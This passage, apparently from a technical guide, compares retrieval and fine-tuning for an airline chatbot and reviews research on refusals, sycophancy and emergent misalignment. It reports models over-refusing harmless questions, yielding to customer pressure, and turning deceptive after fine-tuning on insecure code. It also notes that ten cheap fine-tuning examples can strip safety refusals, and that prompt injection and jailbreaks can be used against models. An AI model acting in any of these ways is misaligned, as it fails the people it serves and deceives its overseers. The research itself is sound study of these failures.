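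Adding safety instructions to the agents did not reliably raise refusal rates. The instructions told the model to consider ethical and legal problems before searching and to check its answer afterwards. With one web agent, they raised Qwen's refusal rate from 55% to 77%, but with the Wikipedia agent, GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 85% to 76%.

Later work suggests that even documents that discourage harm can weaken refusals. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) reports this effect with real, unaltered web pages that argue against what the user wants to do. The paper also notes that when an agent chooses its own query and source, researchers can't tell which choice caused a failure. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) similarly reports that retrieving harmless records of its own completed tasks sometimes led an agent to carry out a request it would otherwise have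 handled safely.

### Refusals of harmless questions

Retrieved text can also make a model refuse too often. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) paired harmless and harmful questions with documents that contained varying amounts of harmful text. Harmful text in the input could make a model refuse harmless questions, and the effect depended on the model, the subject and the arrangement of the documents.

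An airline's chatbot could refuse to tell a passenger whether they may carry medical oxygen because the search returned a page about explosions and dangerous goods. Instructions that make the chatbot more cautious could increase such refusals, so the airline should test harmless questions about sensitive subjects alongside harmful requests, using the same retrieved pages.

### Larger and newer models

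Retrieval seems to reduce refusals less in larger models. Yu and colleagues tested four sizes of Gemma 3 on 250 harmful tasks. With Wikipedia search, the 1B model's refusal rate fell from 82% to 24%, and the 27B model's from 91% to 70%. But in An and colleagues' study, Llama-3-70B was only slightly safer than Llama-3-8B with documents, and less safe than Llama-3-8B without them.

In Yu and colleagues' study, OpenAI's Operator, a commercial agent that could browse the web and use other tools, refused 79% of the 200 harmful requests, compared with 97% for a baseline model without tools. Operator had its own instructions and capabilities other than search, so retrieval may not explain the whole difference.

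The commercial models in these studies are now old, so their refusal rates can't be assumed to apply to current models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results show that a model given documents can still refuse nearly all the requests it would refuse without them, but GPT-4o's show that strong general ability doesn't guarantee this. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left commercial models out of their benchmark because the questions would have broken the suppliers' terms of service and could have led to a ban. They ask researchers with internal access to run the tests and publish the results. An airline that buys a model could ask its supplier for refusal rates measured with documents in the input, since rates measured without them wouldn't reveal whether documents weaken refusal.

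## Fine-tuning to teach facts or the use of documents

An airline could turn every fare rule into a question and answer and fine-tune a model until it reproduces them all, but the model would not work like a database. The airline might prefer fine-tuning to retrieval if its search misses pages and the retrieved documents weaken the model's refusals.

Fine-tuning teaches a model the bereavement rule by adjusting its weights until it is likely to give the right answer to the training question. The same weights also produce its answers about baggage, other airlines and everything else, so some answers that used to be right may change. A customer who words the question differently may get another answer, and one who asks about a rule that doesn't exist still gets a reply. A database stores each rule separately, so someone can change the bereavement rule without affecting the baggage rule, and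 a search for a rule that doesn't exist returns nothing.

### Learning new facts makes other answers worse

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured this side effect in a controlled experiment. They first tested which factual questions Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, taking the most probable answer and 16 random samples each time. They classed a fact as unknown if the right answer never appeared, which happened for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions without giving it documents.

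The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy was usually highest after five to ten passes through the training set, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. By 50 passes it reproduced every training answer, but it did worse on the test. A simple formula fitted the results well:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

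K is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the share made up of unknown examples it has learned. If half the set is known and half unknown, a model that has learned only the known half scores about 40.6%. Learning the unknown half as well lowers this to 36.4%. Each further unknown fact the model learns lowers accuracy by about the same amount.

The formula alone doesn't prove that the unknown facts caused the drop, so the team also trained a model without them. After 50 passes, this model did better than the one trained on everything. With early stopping, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference, because the model had barely begun to learn them. A model trained only on unknown facts for 50 passes correctly answered 55.8% of the questions in its best-known category, compared with 95.6% when the team stopped training early.

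Stopping training early and filtering out unknown facts are therefore simple protections for a developer who wants to change a model's tone or format. They don't help an airline that wants to teach the model its rules, because both methods prevent the model from learning new facts.

### What happens to the old facts

Later experiments used biographies of invented people, so that the researchers knew exactly which facts a model had seen. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models (about 44 million weights by default) on such biographies. As soon as a model learned facts about the people in its training text, it also began to make confident, wrong predictions about people it had never seen.

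The team then fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, its performance on the original people collapsed, although it had learned very little about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse.

Replay, an obvious remedy, mixes some of the old biographies into the new training data. It reduced the loss at the end of training but did not prevent the early collapse. The model starts out confidently wrong about the new people and needs many steps to correct this, and those steps damage the weights that hold the old facts. Replay then mostly repairs damage that has already happened. An airline would also have trouble using replay, because it doesn't have the text its supplier trained the model on.

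Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied which new facts do the most harm. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study, and taught a 1.5B model the facts about 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned the model on questions in which three of these kinds of fact were familiar and the fourth was all new. Its accuracy on familiar facts of the fourth kind was less than half that of a model fine-tuned only on familiar facts. Its accuracy was also lower, by a smaller margin, on the other three kinds and on real questions drawn from Wikidata.

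The share of new facts mattered less than whether every fact of a given kind was new. When the team made some of the universities new but kept the familiar ones in the training set, accuracy fell slowly until new facts predominated. When they removed the familiar ones, even a small number of new facts did severe harm. If an airline trains a model on 1,900 chats about ordinary travel questions and 100 about a loyalty scheme the model has never seen, those 100 chats could do more damage than their 5% share of the data suggests.

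Dang and colleagues' remedy, KnownPatch, puts a small batch of familiar facts at the end of training. When the batch made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts. Shuffling the same examples through the training set worked less well. The batch also helped with kinds of fact that it didn't contain, so the benefit doesn't come only from repeating particular answers.

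### Where the damage occurs

Dang and colleagues attribute the errors to attention, the mechanism by which a model gives some parts of its input more weight than others. After learning new facts, their model gave less weight to the person's name in the question. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns in their own model barely changed, and they reproduced the collapse in a toy network with no attention. They conclude that the damage is mainly in the feed-forward layers, which store most associations between names and facts.

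The models differed in size and training, so each team could be right about its own models. But one of Dang and colleagues' results counts against their explanation. They added a penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their values before training. The penalty greatly reduced errors on the Wikidata questions, even though attention to the names fell further than it had without the penalty. Weaker attention to names may therefore accompany the errors without causing most of them.

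Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) offer a more convincing explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, that new facts interfere with old ones stored under similar names. They taught a 1.5B model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million invented places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the names resembled real ones and by at most 4 when they were codes, although the model learned both sets completely.

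The team also tested intermediate names, made by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of code, and measured how similar the model's internal vectors for the names were to those for real cities. With 10,000 places, the loss rose with average similarity, from 2.1 points at 0.45 to 3.8 at 0.58, 7.2 at 0.64 and 10.3 at 0.71.

A simplified model of memory explains why. Suppose the network stores each fact by linking a vector for the name to a vector for the answer. Training on a new fact then changes the score of any answer to an old question by

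change = learning rate × answer term × overlap

where the overlap measures how far the vectors for the two names point in the same direction. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. Adding up many new facts gives

chance of forgetting ≈ g(m / (η√(S/d)))

Here m is the lead that the correct old answer had over its nearest rival, η is the learning rate, d is the length of the vectors, and S is the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with the old name. The function g falls as its input rises, so a fact with a large lead is safer. Teaching a hundred times as many new facts has the same effect as cutting the lead to a tenth. The formula predicts which facts will be harmed more but not by how many points, and it depends on several simplifications.

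Airline rules look like a bad case on this account. A model's training data covers bereavement fares, change fees and baggage limits at dozens of airlines, all in similar words, so a new rule closely resembles many others. In a related result on reasoning tasks, Dang and colleagues found that errors spread mainly to questions that shared words with the new training examples, whether or not they shared a meaning.

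### A fix that recovers most of the loss

Kaplan and colleagues used real facts to measure the loss of existing knowledge and test a fix. They fine-tuned the 1.5B model on 8,000 facts it reliably knew and 8,000 it did not, then tested it on other facts it had reliably known. Accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first one or two passes, while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. The accuracy of a control model trained only on the known facts stayed stable and ended at 95.8%.

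Their fix, self-distillation, uses an earlier copy of the model as a reference. The team trained the model on known facts for one pass and kept a frozen copy. They then trained the model on all 16,000 facts to give the right answers while keeping its next-token probabilities close to those of the frozen copy. The table compares this with other methods.

| Method | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
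|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Training only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Known facts only | none in the training set | 95.8% |

Self-distillation recovered about 13 of the 15 points, but the share of new facts learned fell by just over one point. It requires a set of known facts for the first pass and extra computing to run the frozen copy alongside the model during training. Keeping the model closer to the copy preserved more old facts but slowed the learning of new ones.

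LoRA, a common way to reduce the computing resources needed for fine-tuning, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. According to the survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), this cuts the number of trained weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000. In Kaplan and colleagues' test, LoRA recovered only about five points, so leaving the original weights unchanged does not protect the facts in them.

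Training only the attention layers preserved the model's old facts by preventing it from learning the new ones. This suits a developer who only wants to teach the model a new format. In the two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, the team had to restrict training further, to a single component of the attention layers, to get the same protection.

Self-distillation also worked in those larger models, keeping accuracy on held-out facts at about 95%, whereas standard fine-tuning lowered it to about 85–86%. Under standard fine-tuning, accuracy fell further, by 18–19 points, on facts that the models knew less reliably. This fits the formula because the correct answers for those facts start with a smaller lead.

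The benefit was smaller on ordinary instruction data. The team fine-tuned the 1.5B model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of requests and replies, and tested it on 229 facts the model had known well before training. With standard fine-tuning, accuracy reached 86.9% after three passes and fell to 79.5% after five. With self-distillation, it ended at 85.2%. The final gap is about 13 questions. Stopping standard training after the third pass would have avoided the loss.

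Training only on the best-known facts also has a drawback, because it lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy on facts it had learned only weakly to about 4–5%, compared with about 14% after standard fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues likewise got higher overall accuracy by training on facts the model sometimes got right (43.6%) than by training on facts it always got right (40.5%).

Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model used to get that question right. An airline worries at least as much about invented answers to questions the model could never answer. Training on unknown facts has long been suspected of teaching a model to guess, because it rewards an answer every time. The team argue against this because the random codes did so little harm, although they were just as unfamiliar as the name-like places. But the test covered only facts the model had known,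 so the training could still have made it more likely to guess about everything else. The airline would have to test that separately, with questions such as the one about a discount for travelling beekeepers.

### Retrieval against fine-tuning

Even if fine-tuning did no harm, it would still have to teach facts as effectively as retrieval supplies them. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, compared the two methods on 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after their models' training data ended. Both methods used Wikipedia as the source. They fine-tuned the models to predict the text of the articles, either alone or together with ten paraphrases of each passage.

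| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Orca 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.1% | 35.3% | 45.6% |
| Retrieval | 87.5% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 50.4% | 21.9% | 51.1% |
| Fine-tuning with paraphrases | 58.8% | 39.2% | 56.6% |
| Fine-tuning and retrieval | 81.0% | 32.6% | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning with paraphrases, and retrieval | 83.0% | 52.0% | 82.6% |

The original models scored above the 25% expected from random guessing, partly because they could reason out some answers. Retrieval added 23 to 42 points, while fine-tuning with paraphrases added 4 to 11. Accuracy rose with each added paraphrase, which suggests that a model must be trained on a fact in many forms before it can use it.

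Combining fine-tuning with retrieval was worse than retrieval alone for all three models. Llama 2 fine-tuned on the unparaphrased articles did worse with retrieved passages than the original model did without any. Training on raw articles gives a model no practice in answering from a passage and may damage its ability to do so.

The test favoured retrieval in one respect, because GPT-4 wrote each question from a single passage that was also in the index. An airline customer's question may need two pages or match none. Retrieval's advantage was smaller on older school and university subjects, such as anatomy and prehistory. Ovadia and colleagues write that retrieval with the original model was consistently better than fine-tuning alone, but their results include two exceptions in 30 comparisons, both with Llama 2. The retrieval scores on these subjects are also the best from five settings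 for the number of passages retrieved, and no single setting was best throughout.

Many companies can fine-tune a commercial model only through the supplier's service. In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested five models from OpenAI and Google using these services. They trained each model on question-and-answer pairs about September 2024 news, invented people, changed medical guidelines and renamed functions in a programming library. Then they asked questions that either reworded the originals or required using the facts.

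The average score on these new questions was 37% for new facts and 19% for changed ones, but results differed greatly between suppliers. Google's models hardly learned even the training answers about news and people, scoring 6% or less. OpenAI's three models memorised 91–100% of those answers, and their scores on the new questions were as follows.

| Test | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
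| News, reworded question | 98% | 66% | 56% |
| Invented people, reworded question | 89% | 35% | 19% |
| Changed medical guideline, applied to a patient | 54% | 36% | 30% |
| Renamed function, used in code | 18% | 6% | 6% |

The service could teach GPT-4o mini facts well enough that it did well on reworded questions. But models had trouble using the facts they were taught. On questions that compared two invented people, such as which was heavier, GPT-4o's score rose only from 34% to 39% after training, and the other models' scores fell. GPT-4o learned that one person weighed 189 pounds but still answered no when asked whether that person weighed more than 150.

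Replacing an old fact was harder than adding a new one. GPT-4o learned to answer that the age for routine vaccination against RSV, a respiratory virus, had risen from 60 to 75. But when asked about a healthy 72-year-old, it still followed the old rule and recommended the vaccine. An airline's chatbot could similarly recite the new bereavement rule but apply the old one when a customer describes their trip.

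Wu and colleagues also changed the year in the news questions to a future one, so the models should have abstained. One model had learned the temperature at a baseball game on 8 September 2024 and gave the same figure, 103 degrees, for that date in 2030. No model handled more than 10% of these questions correctly. Google's models had learned almost none of the facts and still handled only 2% correctly, so the results aren't clear evidence that learning the facts caused the failures.

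The scores are based on only 50 questions for news and 50 for each kind of update. They are also the best results from several lengths of training, which favours fine-tuning. The models date from 2024, and the suppliers may have changed their services since. Wu and colleagues did not test retrieval on the same questions, so their results show how fine-tuning falls short but not how much better retrieval would have done.

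*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) points out that training on question-and-answer pairs can teach the format of the answers along with the facts, so a higher score may not mean that the model knows more. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) cites one earlier study in which training on questions about recent news taught models little, and another in which fine-tuning on generated questions and answers helped considerably and combining it with retrieval helped more. Ovadia and colleagues' poor results for the combination may therefore come from training on raw articles rather than from combining the two methods.

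### Training a model to answer from documents

A developer can also fine-tune a model on examples that include documents in the input. One example might contain the airline's bereavement page, three unrelated pages and a customer's question, with a reply that quotes the relevant sentence. The model practises finding and applying the rule without needing to memorise it, and that skill stays useful when the rule changes.

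This kind of training targets models that fail even with an oracle document, as Pandey's small models often did. *Knowledge Augmented Finetuning Matters in both RAG and Agent Based Dialog Systems* (2025) compares it with prompting alone and argues that it improves a model's use of specialist knowledge.

The best-known method is RAFT (retrieval-augmented fine-tuning), which Zhang, Patil and colleagues introduced in 2024. Most of its training examples pair a question with the document that answers it and several distractors, which are documents that don't answer it. Other examples contain only distractors but keep the correct answer as the target, so the model has to memorise it. This can help when users will ask about the same fixed collection of documents. For an airline, it reintroduces the problem that Gekhman and colleagues described, because the model again learns new facts without evidence.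 It also trains the model to answer when the relevant page is missing. The airline would do better to make the target for the distractor-only examples an abstention, such as "I can't find a rule on this; an agent can check".

Developers can train the search model too. In *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the search model and the answering model separately, together and in two phases. All three approaches improved the answers about equally but differed in how much computing they needed. The best choice depended on whether the training data marked the correct document for each question, and on whether the developer had to search for good training settings. The team scored each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. Such scores can rise when a model uses documents better,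 but they don't measure whether it abstains when the documents lack the answer.

The earlier formula for the error rate, f × m + (1 − f) × g, shows which errors each kind of training can reduce. If training on documents cuts the misuse of evidence (m) from 8% to 4%, the error rate in the invented example falls from 13.2% to 9.6%. If training to abstain also cuts the wrong answers given without evidence (g) from 60% to 30%, the error rate falls to 6.6%. Nearly half of the remaining errors then come from questions for which the search failed, and only a better search or more abstention can remove those.

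The formula leaves out some errors. A model trained to follow documents will also follow last year's fare page, perhaps more reliably than before the training. A model trained to abstain may do so even when the page contains the answer, if the wording is unfamiliar. It also has to recognise when a page is on the right subject but doesn't answer the question, which even GPT-5.5 often failed to do on Linux records. Training for accurate answers can also weaken refusal, as it did in Zhan and colleagues' search agent.

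### Choosing between them

The airline should try retrieval first for any fact that may change, that it wants to cite, or that the model is unlikely to have seen often. Retrieval did far better than fine-tuning on recent events, and updating a page avoids the kind of training that the commercial services did worst at. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* calls retrieval the default for questions about a company's own documents, but warns that it shifts the reliability problem to the search. The airline should therefore start its repairs with the search.

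If the chatbot still gives wrong answers when its input includes the document that contains the answer, the airline can try a stronger model or fine-tune the current one to use documents. The training set should include cases where no document has the answer and the target response is to abstain. The airline should then measure wrong answers and unnecessary abstentions separately, on pages left out of the training set.

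The airline can fine-tune on its staff chats to change only the model's tone or format, but those chats are full of rules the model has never seen. Removing every chat that contains an unknown fact might leave few. Putting the relevant policy page into the input of each training example should reduce the need to memorise the rule, although none of these experiments tested that directly. The airline should also set aside a few hundred questions that the model already answers correctly, and stop training when accuracy on them begins to fall.

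Training facts into the weights makes sense mainly where a search is impossible, for example on an offline device with too little storage for the documents. In that case, the developer should write each fact in many forms, use self-distillation, and test with reworded questions, questions that apply the fact to a case, and questions that have no answer. When a fact changes, the developer has to train again and repeat all the tests, including those on facts that stayed the same.

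## Fine-tuning to correct behaviour, and its side effects

Suppose the airline's chatbot now receives the right fare page but changes its answer when a customer insists that an agent promised 90 days. Retrieving more documents won't help, because the correct rule is already in the input. Researchers call this learned behaviour sycophancy, and developers try to change it by fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning may remove a failure or only make it rarer, and the same run can also change other behaviour or cause a new failure. A limited test can't rule out rare failures, so the results below mostly show reductions rather than removal.

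### Training against ten known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to try to correct ten failures in open models with about 2 to 7 billion weights. The failures included sycophancy, stating known falsehoods under pressure, making claims that a supplied source does not support, and prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in the data it is reading. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and used the score to plan its next attempt. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They never saw the test questions, and the rules barred them from copying a stronger model's answers.

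The team scored each test by how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

Llama 3.2 3B, for example, scored 0.577 on a test of whether its answers kept to a supplied passage. A rise to 0.70 would close 29% of the gap to a perfect score. The team measured each failure with three to five such tests and combined the results with a geometric mean, which drops to zero if any one test fails to improve. A method therefore can't succeed by doing very well on a single test.

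A method counted as "mitigating" a failure if it improved results at least somewhat on every test, even if much of the failure remained. The best method for sycophancy closed 26.4% of the gap.

The team also ran audits in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented new scenarios, talked to the model for several turns and rated its worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. In three-turn audits, training lowered the rating for deception from 7.5 to about 5.7 and the rating for prompt injection from 8.7 to 2.1, but removed neither failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a further test that the agents had not used. The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

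These results are good evidence that a short training run can reduce a failure beyond the tests it was tuned on, but weaker evidence of how large the reduction would be in a deployed product. Each winning method was the best of roughly 150, so its score on the agents' own tests is partly due to luck. The team did not check whether the corrections survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

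In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples raised the early version's audit score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had optimised for that same audit, which covered only the ten failures, so the two models may differ more in other respects.

### Correcting one test at a time

When the agents optimised for a single test, the improvement mostly vanished on other tests. One team had only one prompt-injection test to guide it, and its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other prompt-injection tests, the method closed 2.0% of one gap and widened the other by 11.9%.

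Chen and colleagues repeated this with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training. Three teams each optimised for a different test and made clear progress on it. When the researchers ran each team's winner on the three tests that team had not used, the average change was close to zero.

If an airline trains its chatbot only on messages that begin "Your agent told me", a customer who pastes in an email from a travel agency might still get the wrong answer. The airline needs to train on several kinds of pressure and keep at least one other kind out of training for the final test.

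### What the corrected models did worse

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered scores on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. The winning methods met this standard but still lowered scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of the failures, including hallucination and deception.

Each of these falls was within the margin of error, because the check could only detect drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. But all ten runs showed a fall, which would happen only once in 1,024 times if the runs were independent and falls and rises were equally likely. Some of the runs shared a starting model, so they were not fully independent, but chance still seems an unlikely explanation. The falls matter to an airline because training its chatbot to resist customers could also make it follow the developer's instructions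 less closely, including "answer only from the page below".

Refusing too often was an even easier way to raise safety scores. In a longer experiment, twelve agents spent a week correcting ten failures together in a 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers rejected 73 of the 340 versions they scored, 69 of them at least partly for refusing more harmless requests than the original model. On sycophancy, the highest-scoring version closed 64.5% of the gap, but the best version that passed every check closed only 16.7%.

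The rejected version averaged 1.87 on a ten-point scale of excessive refusal, against 1.01 for the original model. If every conversation scored either 1 or 10, an average of 1.87 would mean an outright refusal in about one conversation in ten. An airline that measured only sycophancy would probably have released this version.

### How the training method affects the result

Training method mattered more than data, at least for sycophancy in one 2-billion-weight model. When Chen and colleagues limited the agents to imitation of examples, the agents closed at most 4.5% of the gap with data they could construct freely, and 6.0% with public data. Adding self-distillation raised the 4.5% to 18.7%. With no restriction, the agents reached 26.4%.

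Self-distillation, which preserved old facts in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, can also be applied to sycophancy. A frozen copy of the model answers the plain question, while the model in training sees the same question with pressure added. Training moves that model's predictions towards the copy's. In the airline's case, the copy would see "Can I apply after travel?" and the model in training would see the same question followed by "Your agent promised me I could". Both would also see the fare page.

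Training only on customers who are wrong could teach the chatbot to contradict everyone. One of the agents' methods avoided this by pairing examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so the model had to respond to whether the statement was true, not just to its presence. The airline could likewise pair each example of a mistaken customer with one of a customer who quotes the rule correctly.

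### Wrong answers that reinforcement learning leaves behind

Reinforcement learning may leave a failure uncorrected even when the model can give the right answer. In *Where RL Breaks*, Wang and Chen (2026) studied this in models trained on mathematics and other questions with checkable answers. They searched the models' written reasoning for short phrases that predicted a wrong answer. For a small model on school mathematics, the phrases included "let's recheck". Stronger models failed at specific operations, such as inverting a matrix.

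During training, the small model's accuracy rose from 0.2% to 47%, but the share of its attempts that contained the warning phrases stayed at 5–7%. For 46% of the questions where an attempt contained one of these phrases, another attempt was correct. If attempts nearly always fail once they reach a certain point, reinforcement learning has few successes from that point to strengthen.

To repair the model, Wang and Chen trained it on 35 million tokens of text containing the warning phrases, taken from the kind of data used in initial training, and then ran the same reinforcement learning as before. They trained a control model on the same amount of text containing neutral phrases such as "step 1". The table shows the final accuracy in four of their comparisons.

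| Model and questions | No added text | Neutral text | Targeted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B, early version, school mathematics | 37.4% | 36.2% | 38.2% |
| OLMo2 1B, released version, school mathematics | 59.3% | 60.0% | 60.6% |
| OLMo2 1B, released version, mixed subjects | 52.6% | 49.5% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, released version, mixed subjects | 72.9% | 72.1% | 74.0% |

Targeted text beat neutral text in 10 of 11 comparisons, though usually by a small margin. Most comparisons used a single run, and results varied by about one point between runs. In the third row, the model would have done better without the repair.

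The method worked best on missing skills. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model failed in all 56 attempts that contained "the inverse of A". After the repair, about half of these attempts succeeded. The small OLMo2 model used "Let's recheck" almost four times as often after the repair, but the success rate of attempts containing the phrase only rose from 5.6% to 6.3%. Neutral text also raised the success rate after warning phrases by a similar amount, so the choice of phrases may explain only part of the gain.

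The repair therefore reduced the failures without removing them, and in one case lowered overall accuracy. It also requires the original model and the ability to repeat the reinforcement learning, and an airline renting a commercial model has neither. The airline can still diagnose failures the same way, by checking whether wrong replies share a phrase or a step and whether the chatbot sometimes answers the same questions correctly.

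### How harmless training data can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can also weaken safety, even when nothing in the training data is harmful. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, and used GPT-4 to rate the replies. Training on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Training on ten examples that contained nothing toxic but taught the model to put obedience first had a similar effect.

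Ordinary instruction sets such as Alpaca and Dolly also weakened refusals, though less. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its safety training, or that training that rewards only helpful replies may shift the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. The airline's 2,000 staff chats resemble these instruction sets, because nearly every chat shows an employee doing what a customer asked.

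Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety in newer models too. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on school mathematics problems substantially weakened the safety of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than harmful data did. Mathematics problems have no obvious connection with refusal, so a developer can't rule out the effect by reading through the training data.

One possible explanation is that the model still detects harmful requests, but detecting them no longer triggers a refusal. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found this pattern in models that process sound. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) makes a similar argument about text models, and contends that it explains why refusals are easy to lose but possible to recover. If so, adding some refusals to the training data might preserve the model's tendency to refuse. Zhan and colleagues'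 search agent became much safer when trained for accuracy and safety together, which is consistent with this.

Fine-tuning does not always cause this loss. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report that GPT-4o refused 99.0% of the requests in a standard safety test both before and after they fine-tuned it on ordinary secure code. They also cite a study in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in one class of models. The size of the effect evidently depends on the model and the data, so the airline has to measure it for its own version.

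### The insecure-code experiment

In emergent misalignment, training on narrow bad examples causes broad harm. It affects replies to harmless questions, not only refusals. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, and Schreiber and Goldstein repeated their main experiment.

The researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on several thousand coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. They fine-tuned a second copy on secure code as a control, to separate the effect of the flaws from the effect of training on code in general. They then asked both copies questions unrelated to programming, such as what they would wish for or what they would do as ruler of the world. A judge model scored each reply out of 100, and replies scoring below 30 counted as misaligned.

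The copy trained on insecure code gave misaligned replies 7.5% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the control. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Betley and colleagues originally found a rate of 20% on the same eight questions. Betley and colleagues had picked those questions because they had already produced interesting replies. On 48 questions that they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is a better guide to how often the effect occurs.

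Most replies therefore remained normal, and the effect varied by question. On the question about a wish, the insecure copy averaged 65.9 and the control averaged 98.0. On a question about a dinner party, the averages were 90.1 and 94.0.

Schreiber and Goldstein also ran broader tests, on which a higher score is better.

| Test of GPT-4o | Original model | After secure code | After insecure code |
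|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding deception | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| Truthful answers to common misconceptions | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| General alignment | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

Refusals barely changed, but deception became much more common. A developer who checked only whether the fine-tuned model still refused harmful requests would have missed the rise in deception.

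The size of the measured effect also depends on the baseline. On the test of truthful answers, the insecure copy scored 19.5 points below the control but 12.0 points below the original model, because training on secure code had raised the control's score. The control is the right baseline for measuring the effect of the flaws, but a developer deciding whether to keep the fine-tuned model should compare it with the original.

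### Which models and data produce it

Training on insecure code does not have this effect on every model. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on it, most of them twice with different random starting conditions, and scored their completions of 240 neutral sentences on a ten-point scale. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion weights, scored 3.1 and 4.4 points lower than controls trained on secure code. Qwen3-235B scored 1.0 and 1.2 points lower. Three other models showed a clear effect in only one of their two runs, and the rest showed none.

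The effect was generally stronger in larger models, although much of this trend comes from the few largest. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment after insecure-code training in all four models it tested: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B. This supports the original finding but can't confirm a size threshold, because the paper tested no small models.

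Training on bad advice misaligns small models too. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned on the general test. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning, but misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. An airline therefore can't assume that a small model is safe, especially since wrong travel advice is more similar to the bad advice in these studies than insecure code is.

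### A persona or ordinary generalisation

One explanation is that the training makes the model behave like a particular kind of character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a pattern of internal activity that it calls a "toxic persona". This pattern was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the model's original training text. Artificially strengthening it pushed the original model towards misalignment more effectively than strengthening any other pattern tested.

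On this account, a malicious character might write flawed code without a warning. Fine-tuning that makes such replies more likely also strengthens the character, so the model answers other questions as that character would. The steering experiment is good evidence that the pattern can cause misaligned replies, but it doesn't establish that every model misaligned by fine-tuning works this way.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that a persona is not needed to explain emergent misalignment. They measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation. After training, closer questions drew more harmful replies, and the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. They also found no single direction of misalignment that transferred between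 models, and report that the effect differs from a change of persona.

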